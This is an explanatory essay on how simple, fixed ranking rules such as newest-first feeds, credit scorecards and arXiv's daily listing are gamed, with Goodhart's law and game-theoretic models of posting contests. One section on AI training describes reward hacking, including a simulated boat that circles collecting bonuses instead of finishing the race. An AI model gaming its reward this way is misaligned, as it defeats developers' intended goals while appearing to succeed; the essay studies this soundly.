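# How simple, fixed ranking rules are gamed, and what this means for AI objectives

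## What a fixed ranking rule is, and why it is expected to resist gaming

A ranking rule turns facts about items or people, called inputs, into a score or an order. Search engines use ranking rules to order web pages, lenders to compare borrowers, and social networks to decide which posts a reader sees first. The weight given to each input can be learned, meaning that a computer fits it to data, or hand-written, meaning that people choose it. Gaming a rule means changing an input to raise the score without improving the quality the score should measure. Spammers and marketers have long gamed learned rules, and many people expect a hand-written rule that is published and then left unchanged to be harder to game.

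The simplest such rule shows posts from the accounts a reader follows, newest first, and nothing else affects the order. It rewards recency rather than quality, even though it looks neutral. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), a study of simulated social feeds, predicted that newer messages would displace older ones "regardless of quality or relevance". *Alternative timelines in Mastodon*, a critique of Mastodon's time-ordered feed, points out that if a friend posts while you are asleep, you will probably miss it. Posts are more likely to be seen if people publish them at the right hour or post often, and some Mastodon users repost their own messages a few times a day for this reason.

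### The belief under test

There is still a good case for fixed public rules, because they avoid two weaknesses of learned ones. A learned ranker may have millions of weights that nobody chose individually. It probably scores some possible inputs far too high by accident, and an attacker who finds one can exploit an error that the ranker's owners may not know about. If the owners keep retraining the ranker on users' clicks, the attacker can also shift the weights by supplying false clicks. "Newest first" has neither weakness, because its whole behaviour follows from those two words and false clicks cannot change it.

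Time order also treats everyone alike, because it ignores an author's history. Two copies of a post made in the same minute appear next to each other, whoever wrote them. Other feeds apparently do not treat everyone alike. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text by different authors in custom feeds on the social network Bluesky. Newcomers, whose posts had not appeared in a feed before, fared worse there than authors with a history in it. Under the study's strictest limit, which compared only copies posted within 30 minutes of each other, the feed was 27 percentage points less likely to show the newcomer's copy at all. In 746 pairs where the newcomer had more followers, the newcomer's copy still ranked lower 74% of the time. The identical wording rules out the possibility that newcomers ranked lower because they wrote worse posts, but the study is observational,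 so it cannot prove that history itself caused the gap.

Anyone can also check whether a fixed rule is being followed. Reece points out in *Unattended algorithms* that a chronological timeline is an algorithm too, but a transparent one, since it puts posts in order by date. A reader who finds yesterday's post above today's knows that the platform has not followed its rule, while the reader of a personalised feed has no comparable test.

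The strongest case for expecting a fixed public rule to resist gaming is that it has no hidden model to exploit, treats everyone the same, and lets anyone verify its results. These properties protect the rule but not its inputs. For example, a user who can't change a "newest first" rule can still get back to the top by posting again.

Campaigners and governments have nonetheless put some weight on it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, told the US Senate in October 2021 that ranking by engagement was dangerous, and asked senators to imagine feeds ordered by time. She predicted that Facebook would object that users would see lots of spam, according to CNN's transcript of the hearing (2021). The Next Web reported her answer that Facebook could demote the spam. This is a sensible answer, but demoting spam takes a second rule to recognise it, and that rule is unlikely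 to be as short or as easy to check as the first.

Five years on, the idea has reached legislation. California has banned personalised recommendation feeds for under-16s (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). The Prime Minister of Australia, in *My feed, My Way* (2026), announced a draft law that would make platforms ask every user whether they want personalised recommendations in their default feed or only the friends and creators they follow. The announcement does not specify time order, but Jean Burgess of Queensland University of Technology, one of the experts in Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, reads the opt-out as essentially a return to a chronological feed. Lisa Harrison of Flinders University cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries, in which only one in five would switch personalised recommendations off. Spammers have little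 reason to target a feed with few readers, so the small audiences of today's chronological feeds may partly explain why they attract little spam.

Lenders and credit bureaus rely on a version of the same belief, and a few bureaus, such as Germany's SCHUFA, publish their formula. Some AI developers share this belief and prefer to train a model on a reward computed by a short program, because they expect the program to be harder to fool than another model.

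### What "simple rule" bundles together

People who praise simple rules usually have several properties in mind at once, but a rule can have some of these without the others. It may be hand-written or learned, published or secret, and based on few inputs or many. It may be fixed, meaning that it does not change in response to how people behave under it, or its owners may update it. Its inputs may also be easy or hard to change, however carefully the rule is written.

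| Rule | Source of the weights | Fixed or updated | Public or secret | Number of inputs | Cost of moving them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-first feed | People | Fixed | Public | One | Very low |
| Search by counting words | People | Fixed | Usually public | Few | Very low |
| Credit scorecard | Often data | Fixed between revisions | Sometimes public | A short list | Low for some, high for others |
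| Personalised feed | Data | Updated often | Mostly secret | Very many | Varies |

A credit scorecard adds up points for a list of facts in a person's credit file. In many cases statisticians fitted the points to the records of past borrowers and then froze them, even though the result looks like something a committee wrote. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, analyze a lender that estimates its weights from borrowers who never faced the model, then publishes the model for the next group, who can respond to it. They also quote the scoring company Fair Isaac on the demand in regulated markets that lenders, regulators and consumers be able to trace how each variable affects the score. Scorecards are therefore good evidence about fixed, simple rules, but weaker evidence about hand-written ones.

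### Goodhart's law

The general reason to doubt that a fixed rule will resist gaming comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set monetary targets. Each bank tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation, and then tried to control inflation through that measure. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reprinted in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

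At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated it in its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart meant his law as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a theorem. Pushing up a proxy sometimes serves the intended goal, and *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes formal work that tries to separate those cases from the ones where it does harm. But the original episode is directly relevant to simple rules, because a monetary target is a single number and it failed without anyone having to find a flaw in a complicated model. Writing a rule by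 hand doesn't avoid the problem either. Someone who writes "newest first" also assumes a regularity, that fresh posts tend to matter more to readers than old ones, without measuring it.

### A value, an input and a cost

A small model makes the law precise enough to use. Every item or person has a true value *v*, which the ranker cares about but cannot see. The ranker sees an input *x* that usually correlates with *v* and computes a score from it. People can raise *x* without changing *v*, but doing so takes resources.

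Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out how far people will push. (The second author is the Goodhart of the law.) In the simplest version of their model, the score is *w* times the input the ranker sees, and adding an amount *a* to the input costs *ca*²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. Suppose that a point of score is worth one unit of money. A person then gains *wa* and pays *ca*²/2, and does best by choosing

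*a* = *w*/*c*.

The score rises by *w*²/*c*. People push more on inputs that carry more weight and less on inputs that are harder to move. Because the weight is squared, doubling the weight on an input quadruples the distortion.

A rule with very few inputs can therefore be distorted more than one that spreads the same total weight over many. If a rule puts a weight of 1 on a single input, the distortion is 1/*c*. If it instead puts a weight of 0.1 on each of ten inputs that are equally hard to move, the distortion is ten times 0.01/*c*, or a tenth as much. Using a single input makes a rule easy to read and check, but it also concentrates the whole incentive on that input.

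Gaming can raise every score without changing the order. If everyone faces the same cost of gaming, everyone adds the same amount, and the ranker still learns who is better. The effort is wasted, but anyone who doesn't make it falls behind. The order goes wrong when costs differ. Let *w* be 1, and take an applicant with a true input of 10 and a cost of 1, who moves up to 11. A second applicant with a true input of only 8 but a cost of 0.25 adds 4, reaches 12 and ranks first. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the ranker knows the costs and that everyone shares them, so they can remove the distortion by subtracting a constant. Gamba and Hennessy let the cost vary between borrowers and hide it from the lender. This makes the lender's inference harder, because a high figure may belong to a good borrower or to one who can manipulate at low cost.

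In a newest-first feed, *v* is how much the reader would care about a post, *x* is how recent the post is, and *c* is the effort of posting again. That effort is small for a person with a phone and close to zero for an automated account.

### Gaming and improvement

Not every response to a rule is gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a contest between someone who publishes a rule and people who can spend money or effort to change their inputs to it. The paper begins with school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in a household is correlated with a child's success at school. If a school admitted children by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the model's terms, *x* would rise and *v* would not change. If the parents read the books with the child, both might rise, and the school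 would have no reason to object.

People can improve an input to a ranking with or without improving the quality it is meant to measure, and the ranker often cannot tell which has happened. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, give the example of a law school that announces a minimum score on the admission test. Applicants will work on their scores, and whether this is bad depends on whether the work also makes them better law students. Gamba and Hennesy quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who fears that borrowers now work so hard on their credit scores that the scores may no longer mean what they used to. But some of that work is presumably paying bills on time, which makes a borrower safer.

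Cofone and Strandburg say that publishing a rule can seriously increase harmful gaming only if the input tracks the real goal loosely enough to be gamed, people can alter the input, altering it is worthwhile for them, and doing so does not change their true merit. They add that the definition of gaming does not fit some cases well. For example, a careful borrower with almost no credit history has an input that understates their merit. If that borrower raises the input without becoming any more careful, the ranking gets more accurate.

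### Reward in AI training

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces an output, such as an answer to a mathematics problem or a movement of a robot's limbs, and a rule assigns that output a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely, and repeats this process many times. The rule may be a hand-written program, such as one that compares the answer with a known solution, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgments to score outputs. In both cases, what the developers want affects training only through the reward.

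This puts the model in much the same position as a spammer facing a search engine. A spammer tries many pages and keeps the ones that rank well, without needing to know why they do. Training likewise keeps whatever behaviour raises *x*, which the reward measures, even though the developers want *v*. TDWI (2026) describes a simulated boat whose reward was supposed to stand for racing well. The boat learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never completed the course. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward in this way without doing the intended task any better.

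A model in training differs from a spammer in one way that makes it harder to defend against. A spammer pays for each attempt and may fear a ban or a lawsuit. A model's developers pay for its attempts, and what limits its ability to change the rule's inputs is mostly the difficulty of stumbling on the right behaviour. If a trick that raises the score is easier to stumble on than the skill the rule is meant to reward, training will tend to find the trick first. Keeping the rule secret does not help much either, because the model never needs to read it. Each reward reveals a little about what the rule favours, and a training run gives millions of rewards.

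## Posting volume in newest-first feeds

An account in a newest-first feed gains attention by posting more often, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that a reader looks only at the top *K* posts. The accounts that the reader follows publish *R* posts a day between them, and one of these accounts publishes *r* of them. A post stays in the top *K* until *K* newer posts have pushed it out, which takes *K*/*R* days on average. An account that adds *r* posts a day, each lasting *K*/*R* days, therefore holds on average

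*Kr*/*R* slots.

In other words, an account's share of the screen is its share of the posts, whatever the posts contain. The same share determines the account's visibility, which is the chance that at least one of its posts is in the top *K* when the reader looks. Any given slot holds somebody else's post with probability 1 − *r*/*R*. All *K* slots do so with probability (1 − *r*/*R*)ᴷ, and visibility is what remains:

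1 − (1 − *r*/*R*)ᴷ.

*Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues, 2018) derives both formulas by treating the feed as a queue in which each new post pushes out the oldest. The formulas assume that accounts post at random times, so an account that chooses its times well can do better than they predict.

Suppose a reader sees ten posts and follows ten accounts, nine of which each post once a day. The table shows what happens as the tenth account posts more.

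| Posts a day by the tenth account | Its slots out of ten | Its visibility | Visibility of each other account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 87% | 61% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 94% | 58% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 99.9% | 42% |

The second daily post adds about 22 percentage points of visibility, while going from three posts to ten adds less than six. Someone who only wants to be noticed can stop at two or three posts a day, but an advertiser who wants to fill the screen gains from every further post. When the tenth account posts ten times a day, it holds more than half of the slots, and the other nine accounts, which post as often as before, each lose about a third of their visibility.

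Real posting rates are far more uneven than this. Hargreaves and colleagues collected every post from thirty political Facebook pages in the eight weeks around Italy's March 2018 election. A few pages published thousands of posts, while most published tens. In strict time order, a page with 2,000 posts would fill a hundred times as many slots as a page with 20. The researchers also set up six Facebook accounts that followed all thirty pages, and recorded what appeared in their feeds. Facebook's ranking filtered the posts so heavily that a page's appearances were not proportional to its output.

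### The posting contest

The table assumes that the other nine accounts keep posting at the same rate, but they can post more too. *Efficiency of Adversarial Timeline Competition in Online Social Networks* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) treats posting in a newest-first feed as a version of the Tullock contest, a game in which players share a prize in proportion to what each has spent. Economists have used such contests to study lobbying. In a feed, the prize is the reader's attention, worth *V* in total, and each post costs *c*. An account that posts *r* times gains *Vr*/*R*, where *R* is the total number of posts from all accounts, at a cost of *cr*.

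An extra post enlarges the account's share, but it also enlarges the total, so each post helps less than the one before. The account does best to stop where a further post would bring in exactly what it costs, which happens when *V*(*R* − *r*)/*R*² = *c*. If *n* accounts are alike, they all stop at the same rate, and *R* = *nr*. Substituting this gives

*r* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*).

With ten accounts, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per post, each account posts nine times a day. Together they spend 90 to share a prize of 100. Each account holds a tenth of the screen, the same share it would have if everyone posted once, but it keeps 1 after costs instead of 9.

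No account can escape this by posting less. If the other nine each posted once a day, the tenth would do best by posting 21 times, for 70% of the screen and a net gain of 49. An account that posted once while the others each posted nine times would have about 1% of the screen.

Raising the cost of a post reduces the number of posts but not the total amount the accounts waste on them. If each post cost 3, each account would post three times a day, and together the accounts would still spend 90. With *n* accounts, total spending is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, whatever a post costs.

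As with other inputs, unequal costs change who gets the most screen space. Suppose one of the ten accounts is automated and has a cost of 0.1 per post, while the others still have a cost of 1. At equilibrium, the automated account posts about 89 times a day and holds 90% of the screen. The other nine each post about once a day and share the remaining tenth, although their posts may be as good as before.

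Xu and colleagues add a player who wants no attention for itself and floods the feed to hide other accounts' posts, such as an established company that wants to keep customers from seeing its smaller rivals. How much it floods depends on θ, the amount it will pay to destroy one unit of its rivals' benefit. When benefit is proportional to attention, *N* ordinary accounts can keep at most a fraction *N*/(1 + *N*θ) of the total benefit they could otherwise have had. Ten equal accounts keep exactly this fraction once θ reaches 0.9, and below that the flooder stays out. As θ rises from 1 to 2, the flooder's share of the feed rises from about 9% to 52%, and the ordinary accounts lose nearly half of their audience.

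In this model, accounts pay the social network for each post, as advertisers do, and flooding never lowers the network's revenue. A platform that sells posts may therefore have little financial reason to stop flooding, at least until readers leave.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

Social networks have often given some readers a chronological feed and compared them with readers of the usual ranked one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, several of which had run such experiments for months or years. The paper notes that the chronological feeds were typically not purely newest-first, because they kept some content-quality filters and diversity rules. It also notes that the experiments measured only effects on readers, not how the people who write posts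 responded. Both points limit what the experiments can show about posting volume.

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher turned off nearly all ranking for 0.05% of users. Writers had little reason to respond, since no marketer would change a posting schedule to reach so few people. Experiments like this show how time order affects posts written for a different ranking, so they cannot show how writers might compete if everyone had a newest-first feed.

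Even so, time order seems to have favored sources that post often. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), posts from Facebook Groups rose to the top in the 2018 test, and people hid 50% more posts. A group combines the posts of all its members, so volume probably explains part of why group posts rose.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's chronological timelines with its engagement-based ones, which favour posts likely to attract likes, replies and reposts. The chronological timelines contained nearly twice as many links. The accounts posting in them had a higher median follower count and were more likely to be verified, a status then held mostly by organisations, celebrities and journalists.

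In an independent experiment on X (formerly Twitter), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to the platform's ranking or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The sample was 4,965 active US users in 2023, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. According to Nature Asia, X's ranking demoted traditional news outlets, so they made up more of the chronological feed.

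News outlets and public organisations tend to post much more than private individuals, so these results fit the slot formula, but none of them isolates the effect of volume. Twitter's ranking may have demoted links for reasons unrelated to how often the accounts sharing them posted.

The best-known experiment ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months, and published the results in *Science* in 2023. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* summarises them. Participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which works out at about a fifth less time. The make-up of the feeds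 changed as well:

| Type of content | Change on Facebook under time order | Change on Instagram under time order |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | −43% | No decrease |

Untrustworthy sources started from a small base, about 2.6% of the average Facebook feed. The participants' political attitudes did not change measurably.

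The rise in untrustworthy content counts against time order, but how much is uncertain because the ranked feed used for comparison changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, report that Meta, which owns both platforms, made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking in that time to suppress false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views in the ranked feed fell by about 24% over an overlapping period. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall, a rough calculation reduces the chronological feed's excess from 69% to about 29%. The periods do not match exactly and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

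Experiments that change the feed for only some people have a further problem. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. If the ranking influenced what those friends shared, it also indirectly affected what the participants saw.

Studies of Twitter found smaller differences in quality, and not all in the same direction. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found news sources in the ranked timeline slightly more reliable and less extreme than those in the chronological one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which readers of the chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. They caution that Twitter's ranking, like Facebook's in 2020, also used quality signals, so those signals, rather than ranking by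 engagement, may explain its advantage. But earlier work by Milli and colleagues, described in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), found more emotional content and more hostility to political opponents in the ranked feed, although readers did not necessarily say they preferred it.

### Simulated feeds

A simulation can give every reader a newest-first feed at once, which no platform experiment has done. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* compared newest-first order with a "hot" order, which puts posts with the most accumulated engagement on top, in four simulated networks modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. Each message had a quality between −1 and +1.

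| Simulated network | Average quality seen, newest-first | Average quality seen, hot | Messages seen by anyone, newest-first | Messages seen by anyone, hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 | 16.9% | 0.2% |

The hot order did slightly better on the Facebook-like and Twitter-like networks, where readers see only what their connections pass on. On the TikTok-like network, where any message can reach anyone, a few early messages attracted engagement and then stayed on top. Their quality was close to random and varied widely between runs. Newest-first order avoided this because newer messages eventually replaced every older one.

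Even in the simulation's newest-first feeds, most messages never reached a reader. That gives an author an obvious reason to post again, but the simulated authors posted with a fixed probability, so they could not post more when their messages went unread. The results therefore compare the two feed orders without any gaming by authors.

In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to five years of Italian political debate on Twitter. One of its parameters measures how much posting more often increases the exposure of politicians and news outlets. Under Twitter's own ranking, exposure grew with posting but less than proportionally. To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers made exposure proportional to posting, as the slot formula requires, and limited readers to accounts they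 had recently retweeted.

The result counts in favour of time order. Attention spread over a wider range of accounts in every simulated run, and the audiences of rival camps overlapped more, though there were 1.5 fewer retweets per user per month. Twitter's ranking had concentrated each reader's attention on the accounts that similar readers liked, and removing that concentration had a larger effect than the extra reward for volume. However, the simulation took the accounts' posting from the historical record, so it describes a chronological feed before accounts notice that posting more gets them more attention and start doing so.

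### Unfollowing as a defence

Defenders of newest-first feeds reasonably argue that readers can counter flooding by choosing whom to follow. A reader who tires of the account posting ten times a day can unfollow it, and each of the nine others then has a visibility of 69%. An account that expects to lose followers this way will consider that loss before each post, and will post less.

Unfollowing works well against one account that posts far more than the others, but much less well when all accounts compete by posting more. If every account posts nine times a day, none stands out as the one to drop. Unfollowing is also all or nothing. Someone whose local newspaper posts too often must choose between too much of it and none, so the newspaper can post too often without losing readers, as long as they still prefer that to nothing. Cunningham and colleagues, who count following and blocking among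 the controls that platforms give users, add that people seldom use these controls.

The defence also depends on the feed containing only accounts the reader chose. A hashtag page or a list of the latest search results shows posts from anyone, and readers cannot block strangers as fast as new ones appear. Friends can also bring strangers' posts into ordinary feeds by resharing them. Guess says in the University of Texas at Austin's summary that most of the political news people see on Facebook arrives through reshares.

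In another of the 2020 experiments, researchers removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but political news fell by more than half, and participants knew less about the news afterward. A rule against reshares is short and easy to check, but it removes useful posts as well as untrustworthy ones.

### Rate limits, caps and merged duplicates

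Platforms can also limit volume directly, most simply with a rate limit, which caps the number of posts an account can make each day. In the contest between ten equal accounts, a limit of one post a day would leave each account's share of the screen unchanged and raise its net gain from 1 to 9, so all ten account holders should welcome it. But real accounts need to post different amounts. A limit low enough to end the contest would also stop a railway company from announcing a second train cancellation in a day.

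A per-author cap instead limits how many of the top *K* slots one account can hold. With a cap of one, an account that posts ten times a day could no longer fill half the screen of a reader who follows ten accounts. But most people follow more accounts than fit on a screen, and then the cap achieves less. Suppose a reader follows 100 accounts and sees ten posts. If one account posts ten times a day and the rest post once, the busy account appears on the screen 62% of the time without the cap and 63% with it, while each other account appears about 9% of the time. The cap prevents the busy account from appearing twice on the same screen, but its frequent posts still return it to the top ten more often than any other account.

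Hargreaves and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, dividing the slots among publishers in proportion to how much the reader cares about each one. An account that posts more then gets no extra space, because each of its posts stays in the feed for less time. If ten equally valued accounts share ten slots, posts from an account that posts once a day stay for 24 hours on average, and posts from one that posts ten times a day stay for 2.4 hours. However, the rule is no longer "newest first", and someone has to decide how much weight each publisher gets.

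All three methods count accounts, and one person can open several. Plain newest-first order gives nobody a reason to do this, since ten accounts posting once a day hold as many slots as one account posting ten times a day. A limit per account does give a reason, because a person who runs ten accounts alongside nine ordinary ones, each limited to one post a day, gets back to 5.3 of the ten slots without breaking any rule. Equal space per account gives that person the same 5.3 slots with less work, because posts from accounts that post rarely stay in the feed longest.

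In a feed built from follows, the reader would have to follow all ten accounts, which is an obstacle. A hashtag page removes that obstacle because a new account can appear there immediately. A platform could respond by trusting new accounts less, and something like this already happens in some Bluesky feeds, whether or not anyone intended it. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* found that newcomers remained at a disadvantage whichever single feed the researchers excluded, so one unusual feed did not produce the result. Ranking newcomers lower makes new accounts less useful to spammers, but it also holds back honest newcomers and gives up the equal treatment that made time order attractive.

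Platforms can also merge duplicates, so that twenty copies of a message take up one slot. Unlike the limits, this works across accounts, but only if the copies are identical. A spammer can change a few words in each copy, and a language model can now write a hundred distinct versions at almost no cost. The platform then has to decide how similar two posts must be before it merges them. If it sets that threshold too low, it will hide posts by separate witnesses who describe the same event in similar words.

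### Gaming engagement instead of volume

Ranking by engagement rewards volume less than newest-first ranking does, but it rewards other tricks. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a place in a feed ranked by engagement. A creator can raise engagement by improving a post or by adding a gaming trick, such as a misleading headline or an insult that provokes people into reposting it with a comment. Tricks take less effort than quality for the same gain in engagement, but readers dislike them and will not read a post whose tricks outweigh its merits.

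A creator who adds more tricks therefore has to add some quality too, to keep the reader from leaving. The better posts in the model thus also contain more gaming, and the researchers found the same pattern in data from Twitter. In the model, making tricks harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people read. Creators put in roughly as much effort as the reader's attention is worth to them, so when tricks take more effort, less is left for quality.

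In the model, engagement ranking can leave readers worse off than a feed that picks at random from the posts they would be willing to read, because creators keep adding tricks until readers have little reason to stay. But some of the creators' spending does improve their posts, whereas accounts in the posting contest spend 90% of the prize on repetition, which doesn't make any post more worth reading.

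Gaming engagement can also take little effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2019 finding that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular Facebook groups and pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement. In 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of the posts and links in Facebook's published lists of its most-viewed content failed basic quality checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied.

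Platforms that rank by engagement can respond by adding quality signals and adjusting them as the tricks change, although the benefit may take a long time to appear. Facebook removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than others, so a one-month test would have favored the removal, but after two years they were less active.

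A successful trick can also gain more exposure in an engagement-ranked feed than in a newest-first feed. In a newest-first feed, an account with a small share of the posts must roughly double its output to double its exposure, and its posts drop out of the top *K* after about *K*/*R* days. In an engagement-ranked feed, one post can keep rising as long as people react to it, with no further work by its author. On the simulated TikTok-like network, a typical message that reached anyone reached about ten readers under newest-first order and more than 4,500 under the hot order.

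## Timing: arriving when the rule looks

Posting more often takes extra effort or money. Choosing a better time for a post takes almost none, because the author has to publish it at some time anyway. A rule that orders items by time therefore relies on an input that most people can change with almost no effort or money.

The best time to submit an item depends on the ranking rule. In a newest-first feed, it is just before the reader looks. In a list that shows the earliest items first, it is just after the list opens. A borrower exploits timing in the same way by paying off a credit card shortly before the lender reports the balance.

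### The race for the top of arXiv's daily list

arXiv is a website where physicists, mathematicians and other scientists post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Every weekday it announces the new papers in each field by email and on the web, and many researchers keep up with their field by reading this list. From late 2001, papers that arrived by 16:00 US Eastern time went into that evening's list. Later papers went into the next day's list, in rough order of receipt, so a paper submitted at one second past four could open it.

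A paper submitted slightly too early came last instead. In 2003, a paper on the first year of data from the WMAP satellite arrived one second before a deadline and appeared 23rd and last (Dietrich, *The Importance of Being First*, 2007). It still became the most cited article in astronomy, but few authors can count on that. Each entry included a full abstract, so a browser window showed only about two of the roughly thirty astrophysics entries without scrolling.

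Many authors timed their submissions to reach the top of the list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) counted astrophysics submissions by time of day from January 2002 to March 2007. The ten minutes after the deadline had five times as many submissions as any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. The habit was also spreading. Dietrich (2008) found that the share of papers arriving within five minutes of the deadline rose from 2.9% in late 2002 to 4.6% in late 2005.

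### Separating self-promotion from visibility

In his first study, Dietrich found that papers at the top of the list averaged about 90 citations, while those in places 10 to 40 averaged about 45. He considered three explanations. More people might read the top entries and later cite them (visibility), or authors might time their best papers to appear at the top (self-promotion). The deadline might also have favoured Americans, who were at work when it fell and whose papers may have attracted more citations for other reasons. He ruled out geography as the sole cause because the pattern was even stronger among European authors, for whom the deadline fell late in the evening.

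To separate the other two explanations, visibility and self-promotion, Dietrich used the original submission times, which arXiv staff recovered from server logs. He compared papers by authors in the Americas, some of whom reached the top of the list without trying because few others had submitted early that day. Among papers in the top three places, those submitted within five minutes of the deadline averaged 34.4 citations, and those submitted more than 90 minutes after it averaged 26.2. Papers in places 26 to 30 averaged 22.0. Visibility therefore explains about a third of the gap between the top papers submitted within five minutes of the deadline and the papers in places 26 to 30, and self-promotion explains the rest.

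Haque and Ginsparg doubted the size of these averages. Dietrich had left out the least cited papers, and by their estimate his cut-off removed at least three quarters of the papers listed first. They instead compared medians for 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002–2004. They classed the 1,049 papers submitted in the first ten minutes as early and those submitted after the first half hour as not early, and dropped the 643 in between because their authors' intentions were unclear. The median was 20 citations for early papers and 9 for those classed as not early.

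They also studied two branches of particle physics, high-energy theory and high-energy phenomenology, which works more closely with experiments. The table shows how far the median first-place paper exceeded papers lower on the list. The download figures cover only the first weeks after the announcement.

| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, papers there by accident | Downloads, all papers in first place | Downloads, papers there by accident |
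|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| High-energy theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| High-energy phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

The boost for papers placed by accident is remarkable, because each paper held its place for only one day, while its citations accumulated over years. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers led to a few early citations, which then led to more.

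Geography could still have inflated this boost, because papers from Asia, which had fewer citations on average, tended to land in the middle of the list. Haque and Ginsparg (2010) tested for this in *Last but not Least* by comparing only papers from Europe and North America. In high-energy theory, papers that landed in first place by accident had a median of 12 citations, against 8 for papers in the middle of the list. In phenomenology, the medians were 13 and 6. But for North American papers alone in high-energy theory, the medians were 12 and 11, so the exact size of the visibility effect is uncertain.

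### When gaming carries information

The racers' papers were also better cited than papers that reached the same place by accident. In astrophysics this difference was statistically significant at each of the top four places, and visibility can't explain it, because both groups were equally visible. Even if every early paper had received the full 44% boost, removing it would still leave a median of about 14 citations, well above 9. The racers also took more care with their entries: 63% listed their institutions, compared with 43% of the others. They may have promoted their work better elsewhere too, so quality may not account for all of the difference in citations.

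Timing a submission to be listed first is still gaming, since arriving at 16:00 doesn't improve a paper. But here the gamed submission times carried more information about quality than ungamed ones would have. An author who waits for the deadline probably thinks the paper deserves attention, while the hour at which an indifferent author finishes a paper has little to do with its merit. The signal was still far from perfect, as about 10% of the early papers in first place had at most one citation.

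This information depends on most authors not competing to submit first. Fewer than 5% of the astrophysics papers were early. If every author used a program to submit in the first second, the order would depend mainly on network delays, which are unrelated to a paper's quality.

The race is also harder on some authors than others, because the deadline fell at 13:00 in California but in the middle of the night in much of Asia. Submissions from Asia to the two particle-physics fields showed no spike after the deadline. In astrophysics, Asian submitters sent about 100 papers just after the deadline in a little over five years. Roughly three quarters of these came from Asian time zones, at local times between 23:00 and 5:00.

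arXiv also had a page that showed the past five days of papers, with each day's papers in reverse order. Most physicists did not use it, but about 85% of computer scientists who read the lists on the web did, so they saw each day's last paper first. In both particle-physics fields, papers that ended up last on the list without being submitted at the last minute were cited more than those in the middle. Some readers may also have skimmed the middle of the list and paid attention again near the end.

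arXiv has since moved the deadline to 14:00 Eastern time, according to its schedule page, *Availability of submissions*. The page does not specify how arXiv orders papers within a list, so it does not settle whether arriving first still puts a paper on top.

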